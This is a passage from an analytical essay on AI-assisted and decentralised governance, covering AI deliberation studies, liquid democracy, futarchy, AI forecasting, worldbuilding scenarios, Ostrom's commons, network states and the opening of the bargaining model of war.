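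Political questions seldom have a right answer, so Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses a measure from research on citizens' assemblies, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the considerations correlate (r₁) and how closely their rankings of the policies correlate (r₂). The index is

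DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |r₁ − r₂| over all pairs)

Suppose two people see the considerations in much the same way (r₁ = 0.8) but rank the policies quite differently (r₂ = 0.2). Their score is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, which suggests that at least one of them hasn't connected reasons to conclusions. Two opponents with −0.7 on both measures would get a perfect score of 1, because they disagree as strongly about the considerations as about the policies. The index therefore does not reward agreement for its own sake.

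Flechtner reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real assemblies. The agents argued as respectfully and as well as people do, but their index scores rose only slightly, and mostly on the less contested questions. They also began with about a third of the diversity of views in human assemblies. Their views spread out during deliberation, whereas people's views usually converge. Instructing the agents to play different characters did not fix this.

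Flechtner also makes this criticism of the Habermas Machine, but it applies better to *Habermolt*, because in the Habermas Machine people write the opinions and choose the winning statement. An AI representative could still usefully read the debate and tell its owner when something important comes up. These results count against treating agreement among the representatives as agreement among the people they represent.

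### Liquid democracy

Under liquid democracy, people who lack the time to study a question can pass their votes to a delegate, who may pass them on. Suppose a club of ten is voting on whether to buy a boat. Ben delegates to Ana. Cem and Dora delegate to Ben, and Emil delegates to Dora. Gus delegates to Fay. Ivo and Jo delegate to each other. Only Ana, Fay and Hana vote directly.

| Votes directly | Also carries the votes of | Total votes |
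|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Cem, Dora and Emil | 5 |
| Fay | Gus | 2 |
| Hana | nobody | 1 |

Ivo's and Jo's votes go round in a circle and are not counted unless one of them votes. Ana therefore controls five of the eight votes cast and can decide the matter alone, although only Ben chose her and Emil may never have heard of her. But if Ben dislikes how Ana intends to vote, he can vote himself, which gives him four votes and leaves Ana with one.

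The largest test took place in Germany's Pirate Party, which won 8.9% of the vote in Berlin's state election in 2011. Its members debated and voted on proposals with a program called LiquidFeedback, which let them delegate their votes on everything, on one subject or on a single proposal. Power became concentrated among a few members. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2012 that delegations had made Martin Haase, a linguistics professor who held no party office, the platform's most powerful user.

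*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) studied nearly 14,000 users of the platform between 2010 and 2013. It confirmed that a few "super-voters" had collected enough delegations that they could, in theory, decide many votes. In practice, they tended to vote with the majority and did not use all their power. The researchers concluded that such users need not be a threat.

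This is only mildly reassuring for a country. Party conferences took the binding decisions and the platform's results were advisory, so a super-voter had little to gain from abusing the position. A delegate who held two million votes on a national tax law would attract lobbyists and perhaps blackmailers. Publishing delegates' votes lets their supporters hold them to account, but it also lets a briber check that a delegate voted as agreed.

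Delegation can also make a group less accurate, even when everyone chooses a better-informed delegate. Suppose nine people must answer a factual question, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote will be right about 73% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If all nine instead delegate to an expert who is right 70% of the time, the group will be right only 70% of the time. Delegating improves accuracy if the expert is good enough or if only the least-informed members delegate.

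People don't seem to be good at judging when to delegate their votes. In two experiments reported in *Liquid Democracy* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022), participants could delegate to better-informed people. They did so more than the researchers expected, and the groups did worse than when everyone voted and worse than when people could simply abstain.

One way to keep votes from concentrating in a few delegates is to cap the number each can carry. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz and colleagues, 2018) suggests asking people to name several acceptable delegates, so that an algorithm can spread the votes among them. In its models, naming even a second delegate greatly reduces the concentration. AI could reverse that gain if millions of people delegated to assistants built on the same model, because its developer could then control far more votes than any delegate in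 the Pirate Party did.

### Futarchy

Robin Hanson proposed futarchy in 2000 and summed it up in the title of a later paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* Voters, or their representatives, agree on a number that measures national welfare. When somebody proposes a policy, two betting markets open. In one, each contract pays a dollar for every point of welfare in, say, ten years' time if the policy passes, and traders get their money back if it fails. The other market offers the same contracts, but they pay out only if the policy fails and are refunded if it passes.

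Suppose the first contract trades at $104 and the second at $101. Traders expect welfare of 104 with the policy and 101 without it, so the policy passes. A trader who thinks the policy will produce only 102 can sell the first contract at $104 and expect to make $2. Traders therefore have a reason to act on relevant knowledge, and will tend to lose money if they act on strong feelings alone. Hayek praised prices for condensing scattered knowledge in this way, and futarchy would extend the method to laws.

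The main objection is that these prices may reflect the circumstances in which a government adopts a policy rather than the policy's effect. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures, five with a strong economy and five with a weak one. The policy would lower welfare by two points in all ten, but the government is much more likely to adopt it when the economy is strong.

| Number of futures | Economy | Policy | Welfare |
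|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Strong | Passes | 104 (would have been 106 without it) |
| 1 | Strong | Fails | 106 |
| 5 | Weak | Fails | 100 |

Average welfare is 104 where the policy passes and (106 + 5 × 100) / 6 = 101 where it fails. The prices are the same as in the earlier example, and the traders have made no mistake, yet the policy does harm. It looks good because it tends to pass when the economy is strong.

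In this example the government decides for its own reasons and uses the markets only as advice. Full futarchy reduces the problem, because the prices determine the decision. If everyone knows before the decision that the economy is strong, traders will compare 104 with 106 and the policy will not pass. But the problem can return when some people know more than others. A trader may reason that the policy will pass only if better-informed people bid up the first contract, and that they would do so only if they had good news about the economy. She will then pay more for that contract, whatever she thinks of the policy. The blogger Dynomight called this a fundamental flaw in 2025, and Hanson replied that it was a minor one.

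Several fixes are possible. Officials could publish what they know, or trade on it, before the decision. The decision could also come immediately after the final price reading, leaving no time for fresh news to influence it. The cleanest fix is to make some decisions at random. For example, a coin toss could decide whether the policy passes in one case in twenty, and only the bets in those cases would count. The coin is as likely to pick the policy in a weak economy as in a strong one. The first contract is then worth (104 + 98) / 2 = 101 and the second (106 + 100) / 2 = 103, so the prices correctly show that the policy lowers the outcome by two points.

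This repair works in theory, but it has two drawbacks. Nineteen bets in twenty would be cancelled, so traders would have much less reason to do careful research unless the stakes were far larger. The state would also have to carry out whichever policy was chosen at random, including some that traders expected to do harm. A city might accept this for parking charges, but no parliament would decide on a war or a pension reform this way.

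### Manipulation, thin markets and the welfare measure

A company that would gain a billion dollars from a law could try to push market prices to the level needed to pass it. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested this kind of manipulation in a laboratory by paying some traders to push a price in one direction. The other traders allowed for it, and prices were as accurate as they were without it. In theory, manipulators can even make prices more accurate, because the chance to win their money attracts better-informed traders. But those traders must exist and have enough money to counter the manipulation. According to Rothschild and Sethi (2016), one trader lost about $4 million betting on Mitt Romney on the Intrade exchange during the 2012 American presidential election, and may have been trying to make Romney's campaign look healthier than it was. A company with a billion dollars at stake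 could afford to lose far more.

Such traders will be scarce in thin markets, where few people trade. A country makes thousands of decisions a year, and each would need two markets that might not pay out for a decade. Someone who can earn 5% a year elsewhere would turn $100 into $163 in that time, so the markets would have to pay interest or offer a large profit. Governments could subsidise trading in the most important markets, but somebody would have to choose them.

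The choice of welfare measure would become the main political dispute. Suppose a policy raises an index of income by four points and lowers an index of social trust by two. If income counts for 60% of national welfare and trust for 40%, welfare rises by 1.6 points and the policy passes, but if the weights are 30% and 70%, welfare falls by 0.2 points and it fails. Lobbyists who now argue about laws would argue about the weights instead. Decisions would ignore anything missing from the index, and agencies would be under pressure to improve the statistics by any means, as Soviet managers were to meet their targets.

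Futarchy works most naturally where the goal is simple. MetaDAO, an organisation of cryptocurrency investors, has used conditional markets in the price of its own token to adopt or reject proposals since late 2023. Its members mostly want that price to rise and can see it every minute, whereas a nation's citizens don't have that kind of common goal.

### How well do AI systems forecast?

AI could help with thin markets, because software can study a proposal about parking charges for a few cents, but it would have to forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute tests this with ForecastBench, a benchmark made up of questions about events that haven't happened yet. It scores forecasts with a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. An 80% forecast of something that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. A 50% forecast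 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

In October 2025 the institute scored superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, at 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101 (lower is better). If the trend continued, AI would catch up around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 was already eight months old, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the 2025 score is best read as a minimum for how well AI can forecast in late 2026. It doesn't show whether the best systems now match the best people.

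Skill at these questions also doesn't guarantee skill at judging policies. Anyone can check a forecast that inflation will exceed 3% next year, but people can check a forecast of a law's effects only if the law passes, and even then they can't see what would have happened without it. AI traders would add little if they all ran on a few similar models.

### Wagner's world and "Cities of Orare"

Jackson Wagner, whose world won a prize in the Future of Life Institute's contest, combines most of these tools. In Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, the American Congress debates the weights in an index of life expectancy, social trust, GDP and other measures instead of passing laws directly. Traders bet on whether each proposed law would raise or lower the index. A law with a positive forecast passes automatically if it is easy to understand,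 respects rights and stays within a few other limits. AI research assistants help to analyse the options. The post also describes liquid democracy as useful, but gives a larger role to futarchy, the system of betting on laws.

Local communities use quadratic funding, in which a public fund tops up small donations to projects such as libraries and parks. In its standard form, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives (100 × 1)² = $10,000. If one person gives $100, it receives only (√100)² = $100. The rule favours projects with many donors over those with a few rich ones, but one person can exploit it by posing as many donors. Reliable proof of identity is even more important when AI can create fake donors.

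These institutions spread through competition. In 2024 China encourages its local governments to automate their paperwork, and some provinces also try AI economic models and prediction markets. The results are better than expected. Neighbouring regions and rival powers copy the reforms because they want the same economic growth. Each reform also makes the next one easier, because a government with better forecasts is better at spotting useful reforms.

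Then, in 2038, American and Chinese military AI systems respond to each other's manoeuvres so quickly that both countries believe for about a day that they are under attack. This "Flash Crash War" frightens governments into the Delhi Accords of 2040, which merge the leading AI projects into one. Wagner credits the improved institutions with making the response strong and well directed. But his prediction markets, which were meant for forecasting, did not get governments to take the danger seriously beforehand.

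Some of these steps have real precedents.

| Step in Wagner's world | Nearest precedent | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Governments automate administration | Estonia's online public services | Very little |
| Provinces experiment and others copy them | China's special economic zones, which began in 1980 | Similar experiments with how laws are made |
| Markets advise decision-makers | Internal prediction markets at Google and Ford | Good evidence that such advice improves laws |
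| Laws pass automatically on a good forecast | MetaDAO | Any city or country that has tried it |
| Rival countries copy a successful reform | Value-added tax, which France introduced in 1954 and more than 170 countries now use | Rulers willing to copy a reform that costs them power |
| Superpowers merge their AI projects | None | The whole step |

The evidence from corporate prediction markets is encouraging but limited. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) found that the markets' forecasts had up to 25% less squared error than experts' forecasts, but managers remained free to ignore them.

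It is more doubtful that competition between countries would spread futarchy. Governments had good reason to copy value-added tax because it brings them money, but futarchy would take decisions away from the people who have to adopt it. One partial precedent is a 1989 New Zealand law under which politicians agree an inflation target and the central bank chooses how to meet it. Dozens of countries later adopted similar arrangements. This is close to voting on values and leaving the means to others. But inflation is a single number that statisticians publish every few months, and a central banker can explain a decision to parliament and change course. National welfare in ten years' time is much harder to measure, and a market price comes with no explanation that parliament could question.

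Competition also favours reforms with quick and visible benefits. Others will copy a province that raises growth by 2% in three years, but they may not copy one that prevents a disaster, because nobody sees a disaster that didn't happen. Countries that compete for investment may copy each other's tax breaks long before they copy prediction markets.

"Cities of Orare" makes AI and betting markets even more central. It won a different competition, presented in Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*. AI-powered prediction markets called Orare spread across Africa and beyond, leading to more decentralised government, better health and stronger economies. Wagner's reforms begin in China and lead the great powers to put advanced AI under joint control, whereas in "Cities of Orare" the same basic tool disperses power. Both outcomes are conceivable, because a central planner can use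 a prediction market as easily as a town council can. Either could use the markets to forecast a policy's effects, but the law would still have to specify who may act on the forecast.

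## Could society govern itself without a central state?

The results of prediction markets and AI mediation go to somebody with the power to act on them, so far usually a government. In their "World of Views", Veitas and Weinbaum want to replace that government with voluntary coalitions of people and machines.

### A World of Views

Their case starts with fragility, the essayist Nassim Taleb's term for the condition of things that suffer from shocks and disorder, like a china cup. They think society is becoming more fragile for these reasons:

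- Hyper-connectivity: nearly everyone has links to many others, so a local disease outbreak or computer virus can soon become a global one.
- Reflexivity: people's beliefs about a system change the system. Traders who expect a share to fall will sell it, which makes it fall.
- Accelerating change: events come faster than institutions can process information about them.

Institutions tend to respond by restricting people to more predictable behaviour. Veitas and Weinbaum compare this to someone who keeps protecting an injured limb after it has healed and ends up weaker. They add that officials rely on statistical models that fail for many social quantities. From a sample of a thousand people, for example, a statistician can estimate the height of the tallest person on Earth fairly well, but not the wealth of the richest.

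One proposal is to make society antifragile, Taleb's word for things that gain from shocks. The example given is evolution, in which most species die out but a useful invention, such as the machinery for copying DNA, spreads to nearly all life. Society could work the same way if its communities were diverse, modular and open. Diverse communities try many ways of living. Modular ones can replace one practice without disturbing the rest, so a failure stays local. Open ones borrow what has worked elsewhere.

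As an invented example, suppose 100 communities each spend 1 point trying a new way of running a clinic. Two of the experiments succeed, and each success is worth 2 points to any community that uses it. If no community copies another, together they spend 100 points and gain 4. If they all copy both successes, they gain 400. But if they also all copy a third clinic, whose popular new drug turns out to have a side effect that does 5 points of harm to each community, the total loss of 500 points exceeds the gain.

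Antifragility depends on copying successes faster than failures, and people often can't tell them apart in time. Veitas and Weinbaum admit that amplifying only the good events would take perfect foresight. They rely instead on people dealing mostly with others who share their worldview, which would leave partial barriers between groups even in a connected world. These barriers might slow the spread of a bad idea, but they would be less effective against a virus. Evolution also produces a great many extinctions along with its successes, and such failures are much harder to accept when the experiments are towns.

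Distributed social governance, the political side of the proposal, has no tax-funded budget. Members put their own money or work into whatever they think worthwhile, such as sending astronauts to Mars, and they can belong to several coalitions at once. If one coalition collapses, others that overlap with it take over its functions. Veitas and Weinbaum reject world government because it would add another layer of hierarchy, and they doubt that any top-down body could keep up with unpredictable change.

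This vision of a society without a central state depends on material abundance. Its proponents expect technology to make food, energy, health care and physical safety practically unlimited, or at least plentiful enough that aggressive competition stops making economic or political sense. People would then choose a way of life partly by taste, as they now choose clothes. But some things stay scarce however productive the machines are. Only one group can build on a particular bay, and people have fought over holy places even when they had plenty to eat.

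Veitas and Weinbaum also concede that their vision requires a fundamental change in human psychology and doesn't promise peace or safety to every individual. The second concession is serious in a plan to replace states, since Hobbes's citizens obey the state in return for safety.

### Mezza-Garcia's case for anarchy

In her undergraduate political science thesis in Bogotá, *Self-organized sociopolitical interactions as the best way to achieve organized patterns*, Mezza-Garcia (2013) argues that governments are structured like a tree, with orders passing down the branches, while society is a web of people who influence each other directly. She thinks people could keep order without a leader, as shoals of fish and swarms of bees do.

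She argues that no leader could cope by imagining a community of 50 people, which she calculates has 2⁵⁰ possible states, or more than a quadrillion. The number is correct but proves little. A chess player finds good moves without examining every possible game, and a rule to drive on the left coordinates millions of drivers without anyone listing where their cars might be. Fifty people with no leader face just as many possibilities and may well settle on a bad one. Fish are also a poor guide to politics, because a shoal doesn't have to decide how to fund public services such as sewers.

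Mezza-Garcia proposes decentralising governments step by step and letting citizens participate directly in decisions until government and society are the same thing. Simple protocols, such as respect for life, would replace constitutions. She calls the result anarchy, meaning order without rulers, and expects it to be more peaceful because there would be no top position to capture. She doesn't explain who would stop someone who broke the protocols. She acknowledges that hierarchies may form in parts of the network, and that the people now at the top might still end up with the most connections.

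She left testing her idea by computer simulation to later work. She later promoted a floating community that the company Blue Frontiers hoped to build in French Polynesia. The Seasteading Institute, a non-profit that promotes floating settlements, had signed an agreement with the government there in January 2017, but the agreement lapsed amid local opposition.

### Sixty-six voters in ancient Mexico

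In *Can Government Be Self-Organized?*, Froese, Gershenson and Manzanilla (2014) simulated Teotihuacan, a city near modern Mexico City that may have had no kings. It had at least 80,000 inhabitants by about 150 AD. Archaeologists there have found none of the royal tombs, portraits or dynastic inscriptions that other cities in the region left behind.

The simulation has 66 voters, one for each temple in 22 three-temple complexes that may have served as neighbourhood centres. Each voter chooses between two options, +1 and −1, and wants to agree with the others. Voter i's satisfaction is

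uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the votes of i and j, and wᵢⱼ is how much i cares about agreeing with j. The weight is 1 for each of the two colleagues in the same complex and 0.01 for each of the 63 other voters. The voters take turns in random order, each picking the option that satisfies them more.

This easily gets stuck. Suppose a voter's two colleagues choose +1 and all 63 outsiders choose −1. She scores 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 if she votes with her colleagues and −1.37 if she switches, so she stays with +1, as do her colleagues. Each neighbourhood can lock in its own choice this way, leaving the city split even though everyone would be happier with full agreement.

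Froese and colleagues then added rituals. From time to time, all 66 votes change at random, to represent a festival at which people drop their normal roles. The voters settle down again, and each slightly strengthens her ties to those who now agree with her and weakens the rest. Wide agreement can arise from more starting points than narrow agreement, so it occurs more often and changes the ties more as these small adjustments accumulate. The network also combines features of the partial agreements it has been through, so it can reach a full agreement it has never reached before. In one run, this first happened after the 56th ritual, and it happened every time from the 77th onwards. At two festivals a year, 77 rituals would take about 38 years.

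| Structure of the city | Full agreement without rituals | Full agreement after 200 rituals |
|---|---|---|
| 22 neighbourhoods | 64 of 20,000 trials | 19,993 of 20,000 trials |
| The same neighbourhoods grouped into four districts | 53 of 20,000 trials | 7,544 of 20,000 trials |

Rituals help less when there are districts, because voters who care more about their own district can hold out as a bloc. Froese and colleagues connect this with the city's collapse around 550 AD. Its housing compounds and districts seem to have become more independent before then. Archaeologists already knew about that trend, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

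The voters' problem is also easy because everybody wants to agree and neither option is better than the other, as with choosing which side of the road to drive on. The voters are selfish, but none of them can gain by letting the others pay for the temple. The simulation therefore leaves out free-riding, which is the usual reason for doubting that a large city could govern itself collectively. Somebody presumably also had to set the date of the festival. Finally, a unanimous decision can still be a bad one, such as a decision to build on a flood plain.

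Froese and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. It shows that widespread coordination is possible in principle without a ruler, but not whether Teotihuacan had one. The archaeological evidence for a ruler is mixed. Most of the population lived in solid housing, in more than 2,000 large compounds, and no surviving picture shows one person subjugating another. But the whole city follows a single alignment, and its three great pyramids contain hundreds of burials, many probably of sacrificial victims. *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states* cites the archaeologist George Cowgill, who sees strong evidence of bureaucratic offices in the region by the last century BC.

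The mechanism may not favour equality. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) lists a 2018 follow-up by Froese and Manzanilla whose subtitle states that communal ritual "makes social hierarchy more effective".

### Ostrom's commons

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied free-riding in real communities and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for the work. In the standard example, ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $10 but does $20 of damage to the grass, a loss all ten share equally. The owner loses only $2 and comes out $8 ahead. If all ten add a cow, each gains $10 but loses $20. The biologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968, and many economists concluded that only private ownership or government control could prevent it.

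In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom showed that people who share a resource often prevent its overuse themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day. This gave everyone a turn at the best spots, and whoever was due at one had a strong incentive to notice an intruder.

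The arithmetic shows why monitoring matters so much. If cheats have a chance q of being caught and then pay a fine F, the extra cow is worth having only if

8 > qF

When neighbours catch half the cheats, any fine above $16 is enough to deter them. If a distant inspector catches one in twenty, the fine has to exceed $160. Villagers who walk past the pasture every day can monitor it with little extra effort.

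Ostrom also studied failures, and she drew eight design principles from the comparison.

| Principle | In practice |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on use match the supply, and duties match the benefits |
| Collective choice | Most people who live under the rules can help to change them |
| Monitoring | The users keep watch, or appoint someone who answers to them |
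| Graduated sanctions | A first offence costs little and repeated offences cost more |
| Conflict resolution | People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby |
| Right to organise | Outside governments do not overrule the users' institutions |
| Nested organisation | In large systems, small groups form part of bigger ones |

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found the principles well supported.

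Ostrom's cases are the best evidence that people can govern themselves without orders from above, but they fit the World of Views badly. Her lasting communities had firm boundaries and long shared histories, whereas Veitas and Weinbaum want fluid membership and institutions with no lasting identity. A member who can leave freely has little reason to fear a fine. Most of the cases were also small. Ostrom estimated that between 50 and 15,000 people depended on each resource, and each resource lay within a single country.

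### Many centres of decision

Ostrom thought larger societies could use the same strengths through polycentric governance, in which many overlapping centres of government each have some independence. Her husband Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, had described American cities this way in 1961. A typical metropolitan area had dozens of councils, school boards and water agencies, and reformers wanted to merge them into one efficient government.

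Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the reformers' claim on the police. In her Nobel lecture she said they had not found one case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller departments in similar neighbourhoods across several measures. Crime laboratories and radio dispatch benefited from larger scale, so it made sense for small departments to share them. Polycentric governance gives each task to a body of a suitable size, which also reduces how much the top of a hierarchy has to handle.

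But the small police departments were funded by taxes and sent suspects to public courts. State institutions were just as important in another of her cases, the groundwater under Los Angeles. The cities and companies that were pumping it dry went to court, negotiated cuts among themselves and had a judge make the settlement binding. Most of the evidence for polycentric governance comes from groups like these, which governed themselves with the help of a state. It supports moving power away from central government much more strongly than it supports abolishing central government.

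### Digital nations

Others would keep nations but detach them from territory. The Kenyan finalists in the Future of Life Institute's contest imagined a world of "digital nations". The institute's podcast on that world raised the question of whether poor countries damaged by climate change would go digital by choice or because they had to.

Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 11,000 people, already faces that question. Its government announced in 2022 that it would build a digital copy of the country as the sea rose, and in 2023 it amended the constitution to say that Tuvalu remains a state even if it loses its land. A digital Tuvalu could preserve records and culture, and might help defend claims to fishing grounds, but it can't house anyone. When Australia opened a ballot in 2025 for 280 residence visas a year, applications covered more than 8,000 Tuvaluans, including family members.

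In *The Network State* (2022), the investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes a state that begins as an online community. Its members would form around a shared moral purpose and learn to act together. They would then pay for pieces of land around the world, link them through the internet, publish a census of the community's people and property, and seek diplomatic recognition. His fuller definition includes a recognised founder, which makes a network state more like a start-up company than a self-organised society. Members who dislike the founder's decisions are supposed to leave.

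| Attempt | What it had achieved | Its dependence on a state |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's e-residency, from 2014 | Over 120,000 people by 2025 with a digital identity they can use to run an Estonian company from abroad | The Estonian state runs it, and it gives no right to live or vote there |
| Próspera, from 2020 | A business zone on the Honduran island of Roatán with its own regulations, low taxes and arbitration | It needed a special Honduran law |
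| Zuzalu, 2023 | About 200 people lived together in Montenegro for two months | They were visitors under Montenegrin law |
| Network School, from 2024 | Srinivasan's campus in a Malaysian hotel, with a few hundred residents by 2025 | Malaysia supplies the visas, police and courts |

No established state appears to have recognised any network state as an equal. Próspera has come closest to governing territory, but its position is insecure. The Honduran Congress repealed the law behind it in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company behind Próspera has brought a claim against Honduras before a World Bank arbitration body, relying on a trade treaty between states. It is seeking up to about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of the country's output in 2022. The party that created the zones returned to the presidency in January 2026, so Próspera may yet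 survive, though much depends on who governs Honduras.

### Who pays, and who gets left behind?

Even with full recognition, voluntary communities would have to pay for things that benefit people whether or not they contribute. Suppose a thousand people live behind a sea wall that needs $100,000 of repairs, and the repairs are worth $300 to each of them. The organisers ask everyone for $100. Each resident can reason that her payment hardly affects whether the wall gets repaired, and that a repaired wall will protect her whether or not she pays.

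The organisers could promise to collect the money only if pledges reach the full amount. Nobody would then risk paying for half a wall, but anyone who expects the others to reach the target still saves $100 by staying out. Quadratic funding, as in Wagner's world, doesn't solve this problem, because somebody has to fill the public fund it draws on. Voluntary funding suits the Mars mission better than the sea wall, because enthusiasts will pay for a rocket even if others don't. Veitas and Weinbaum require everyone to support the common platform, which is a tax if anyone enforces it.

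Free movement can also separate people who need help from people who could pay for it. Suppose ten members of a 100-person coalition need care that costs $5,000 a year each. If everyone shares the cost equally, each member pays $500 a year. If the 90 healthy members leave for a coalition that accepts only healthy people, they pay nothing, and the ten left behind must each pay the full $5,000. This could happen without any ill will, because a slightly cheaper rival coalition would be enough to draw healthy members away. Abundance might make the care nearly free, but until then the proposal works least well for people who need expensive care.

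Some people can't leave. A child doesn't choose the coalition she is born into, and someone with dementia can't compare the alternatives. Veitas and Weinbaum state that the rules of their system would not set norms such as protecting the weak from the powerful. If a community refused a girl schooling or medicine, it is unclear who could overrule it.

States handle such cases imperfectly too. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But a court outside the community heard the arguments and could have decided the other way. A right to leave a community offers little protection unless some outsider is strong enough to enforce it, and an outsider who can enforce it in every community already does part of a state's job.

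### Disputes and defence

An online community can settle a dispute by splitting, with each side keeping a complete copy of the shared record, but territorial communities can't copy the land and water they share. In 2016 an attacker drained about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. Most users agreed to rewrite the record and return the money. Others objected on principle and kept the original record, which survives as Ethereum Classic. If a factory in one territorial coalition poisoned a river that another drank from, the two coalitions would need a judge whose ruling bound them both.

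Medieval Iceland is perhaps the closest historical parallel to the World of Views. From about 930 it had a common assembly and courts but no king, army or police, and a farmer could, within limits, choose which chieftain to follow. Whoever won a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment himself, so weaker people needed powerful friends. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families controlled most of the chieftaincies, and their feuds grew into civil war. From 1262 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king. The system had lasted more than three hundred years, longer than most present-day states have existed. However, hundreds of miles of ocean had protected it from invaders.

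Few societies have that advantage. Suppose twenty coalitions have 100 guards each, and an aggressor has 500. Together the coalitions outnumber the aggressor four to one, but it can defeat them one at a time, and each would prefer the others to do the fighting. An alliance won't deter many aggressors if its members may leave when danger comes, but an alliance that forbids them to leave has begun to turn into a state. Veitas and Weinbaum hope that abundance will remove the motive for war. Even if it eventually does, the coalitions would first have to survive the transition next to states that still had armies.

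The Zapatista communities of Chiapas, in southern Mexico, have run their own schools, clinics and courts since their uprising in 1994. They also have an army with commanders and ranks. In November 2023, while drug cartels were fighting over the region, they announced that they had dissolved their autonomous municipalities and moved power down to village governments. One reason they gave was that the old structure had come to resemble a pyramid.

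### Hubs and maintainers

Pyramids can also grow in networks that nobody designed. If newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has many connections, early success brings more success. In the standard model of this process, which the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, a member's number of links grows as

k = m √(t / tᵢ)

Here m is the number of links each newcomer makes, t is the present size of the network and tᵢ is its size when the member joined. When the network has 10,000 members, the hundredth member to join has about ten times as many links as the newest, although every member followed the same rule.

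Veitas and Weinbaum describe how the internet began with fairly equal nodes and came to depend on a few huge hubs such as Google and Facebook, which left it open to surveillance and attack. They hoped that tools such as Bitcoin and Git, a system for sharing computer code without a central server, would reverse the trend. Most open projects that use Git have since gathered on one website, GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018. Two groups of Bitcoin miners have recently produced around half of all new blocks.

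Mezza-Garcia argues that a hub is not a ruler, because the web pages that link to Google are not subordinate to it. Google can't tax or imprison anyone, but a shop can lose half its customers when Google changes its rankings, and the shop has no vote on the change. The shop can leave Google, but leaving is hard because everyone else still uses it.

Veitas and Weinbaum's best example, open-source software, has developed in a similar way. The eight programmers behind the Apache web server set up a foundation in 1999, with members, by-laws, an elected board and, later, corporate sponsors. Linus Torvalds still makes the final decision on what goes into Linux, with ranks of maintainers below him. In 2017 the Linux Foundation found that unpaid developers wrote only about 8% of recent changes to Linux's core. These projects fit what Gershenson calls guided self-organisation, in which people steer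 a self-organising system towards a result they want.

Where nobody provides that structure, important work can go undone. OpenSSL, which protected much of the world's web traffic, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in a small program called XZ Utils. The person who planted it had spent more than two years winning the trust of the program's overworked maintainer.

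Open source has a safeguard against bad rulers, because anyone may copy the code and start a rival version, called a fork. The web server nginx, another of Veitas and Weinbaum's examples, now belongs to the company F5. In 2024 one of its main developers accused F5's managers of interfering and started his own version. Maintainers who know this can happen have a reason to listen. But forking is practical only because software takes almost no effort to copy, and the residents of a badly run town can't copy its houses and hospital. Open-source licences also rest on copyright law, which state courts enforce.

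### Trying it out on a computer

A failed experiment on a whole society would hurt real people, so it makes sense to experiment on simulated societies first. *Artificial Utopia* (Oswald, 2025) proposes testing alternative political and economic systems in simulation, starting with citizens' assemblies and firms run democratically by their workers. Both already exist, so researchers can compare the simulations with real cases. Some worker co-operatives, for example, have failed because they kept unprofitable departments open or because unintended hierarchies developed.

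*Artificial Utopia* is a research agenda and reports no simulation results of its own. Oswald mentions an earlier project that simulated small communities planning production and trade according to need, without ordinary markets, but says such studies have so far yielded few lessons for policy. He also warns that simulating people in more detail may not produce better science, because every added detail brings more uncertainty.

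A useful test of distributed social governance would include what the Teotihuacan simulation left out, such as people who can refuse to pay for a sea wall, people who cannot leave, and coalitions that occasionally attack their neighbours. Researchers could then vary the cost of moving or the degree of abundance to find the point at which coalitions break down or merge into something like a state. The result would still depend on the programmers' assumptions about behaviour, as it did when Fernández Salguero's simulated planner outperformed a market. Language models might make the behaviour more realistic, but Oswald points out that they learn from the writing of present-day cultures and may not show how values would change in a new kind of society. This is a particular problem for testing the World of Views, which depends on people changing.

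## Does lasting peace need a world authority?

War destroys lives and wealth, so two rivals would usually both do better by agreeing on roughly the division that fighting would have produced. This is true of states and would be true of the voluntary coalitions that Veitas and Weinbaum want in their place. The case for a world authority therefore depends on what stops rivals from making or keeping such agreements, and on whether anything short of such an authority can remove that obstacle.

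### Why rational rivals fight

The usual answer comes from the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, such as a disputed province. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. A can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both do better with any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. That range is 0.2 wide because peace avoids their combined losses of 0.2.

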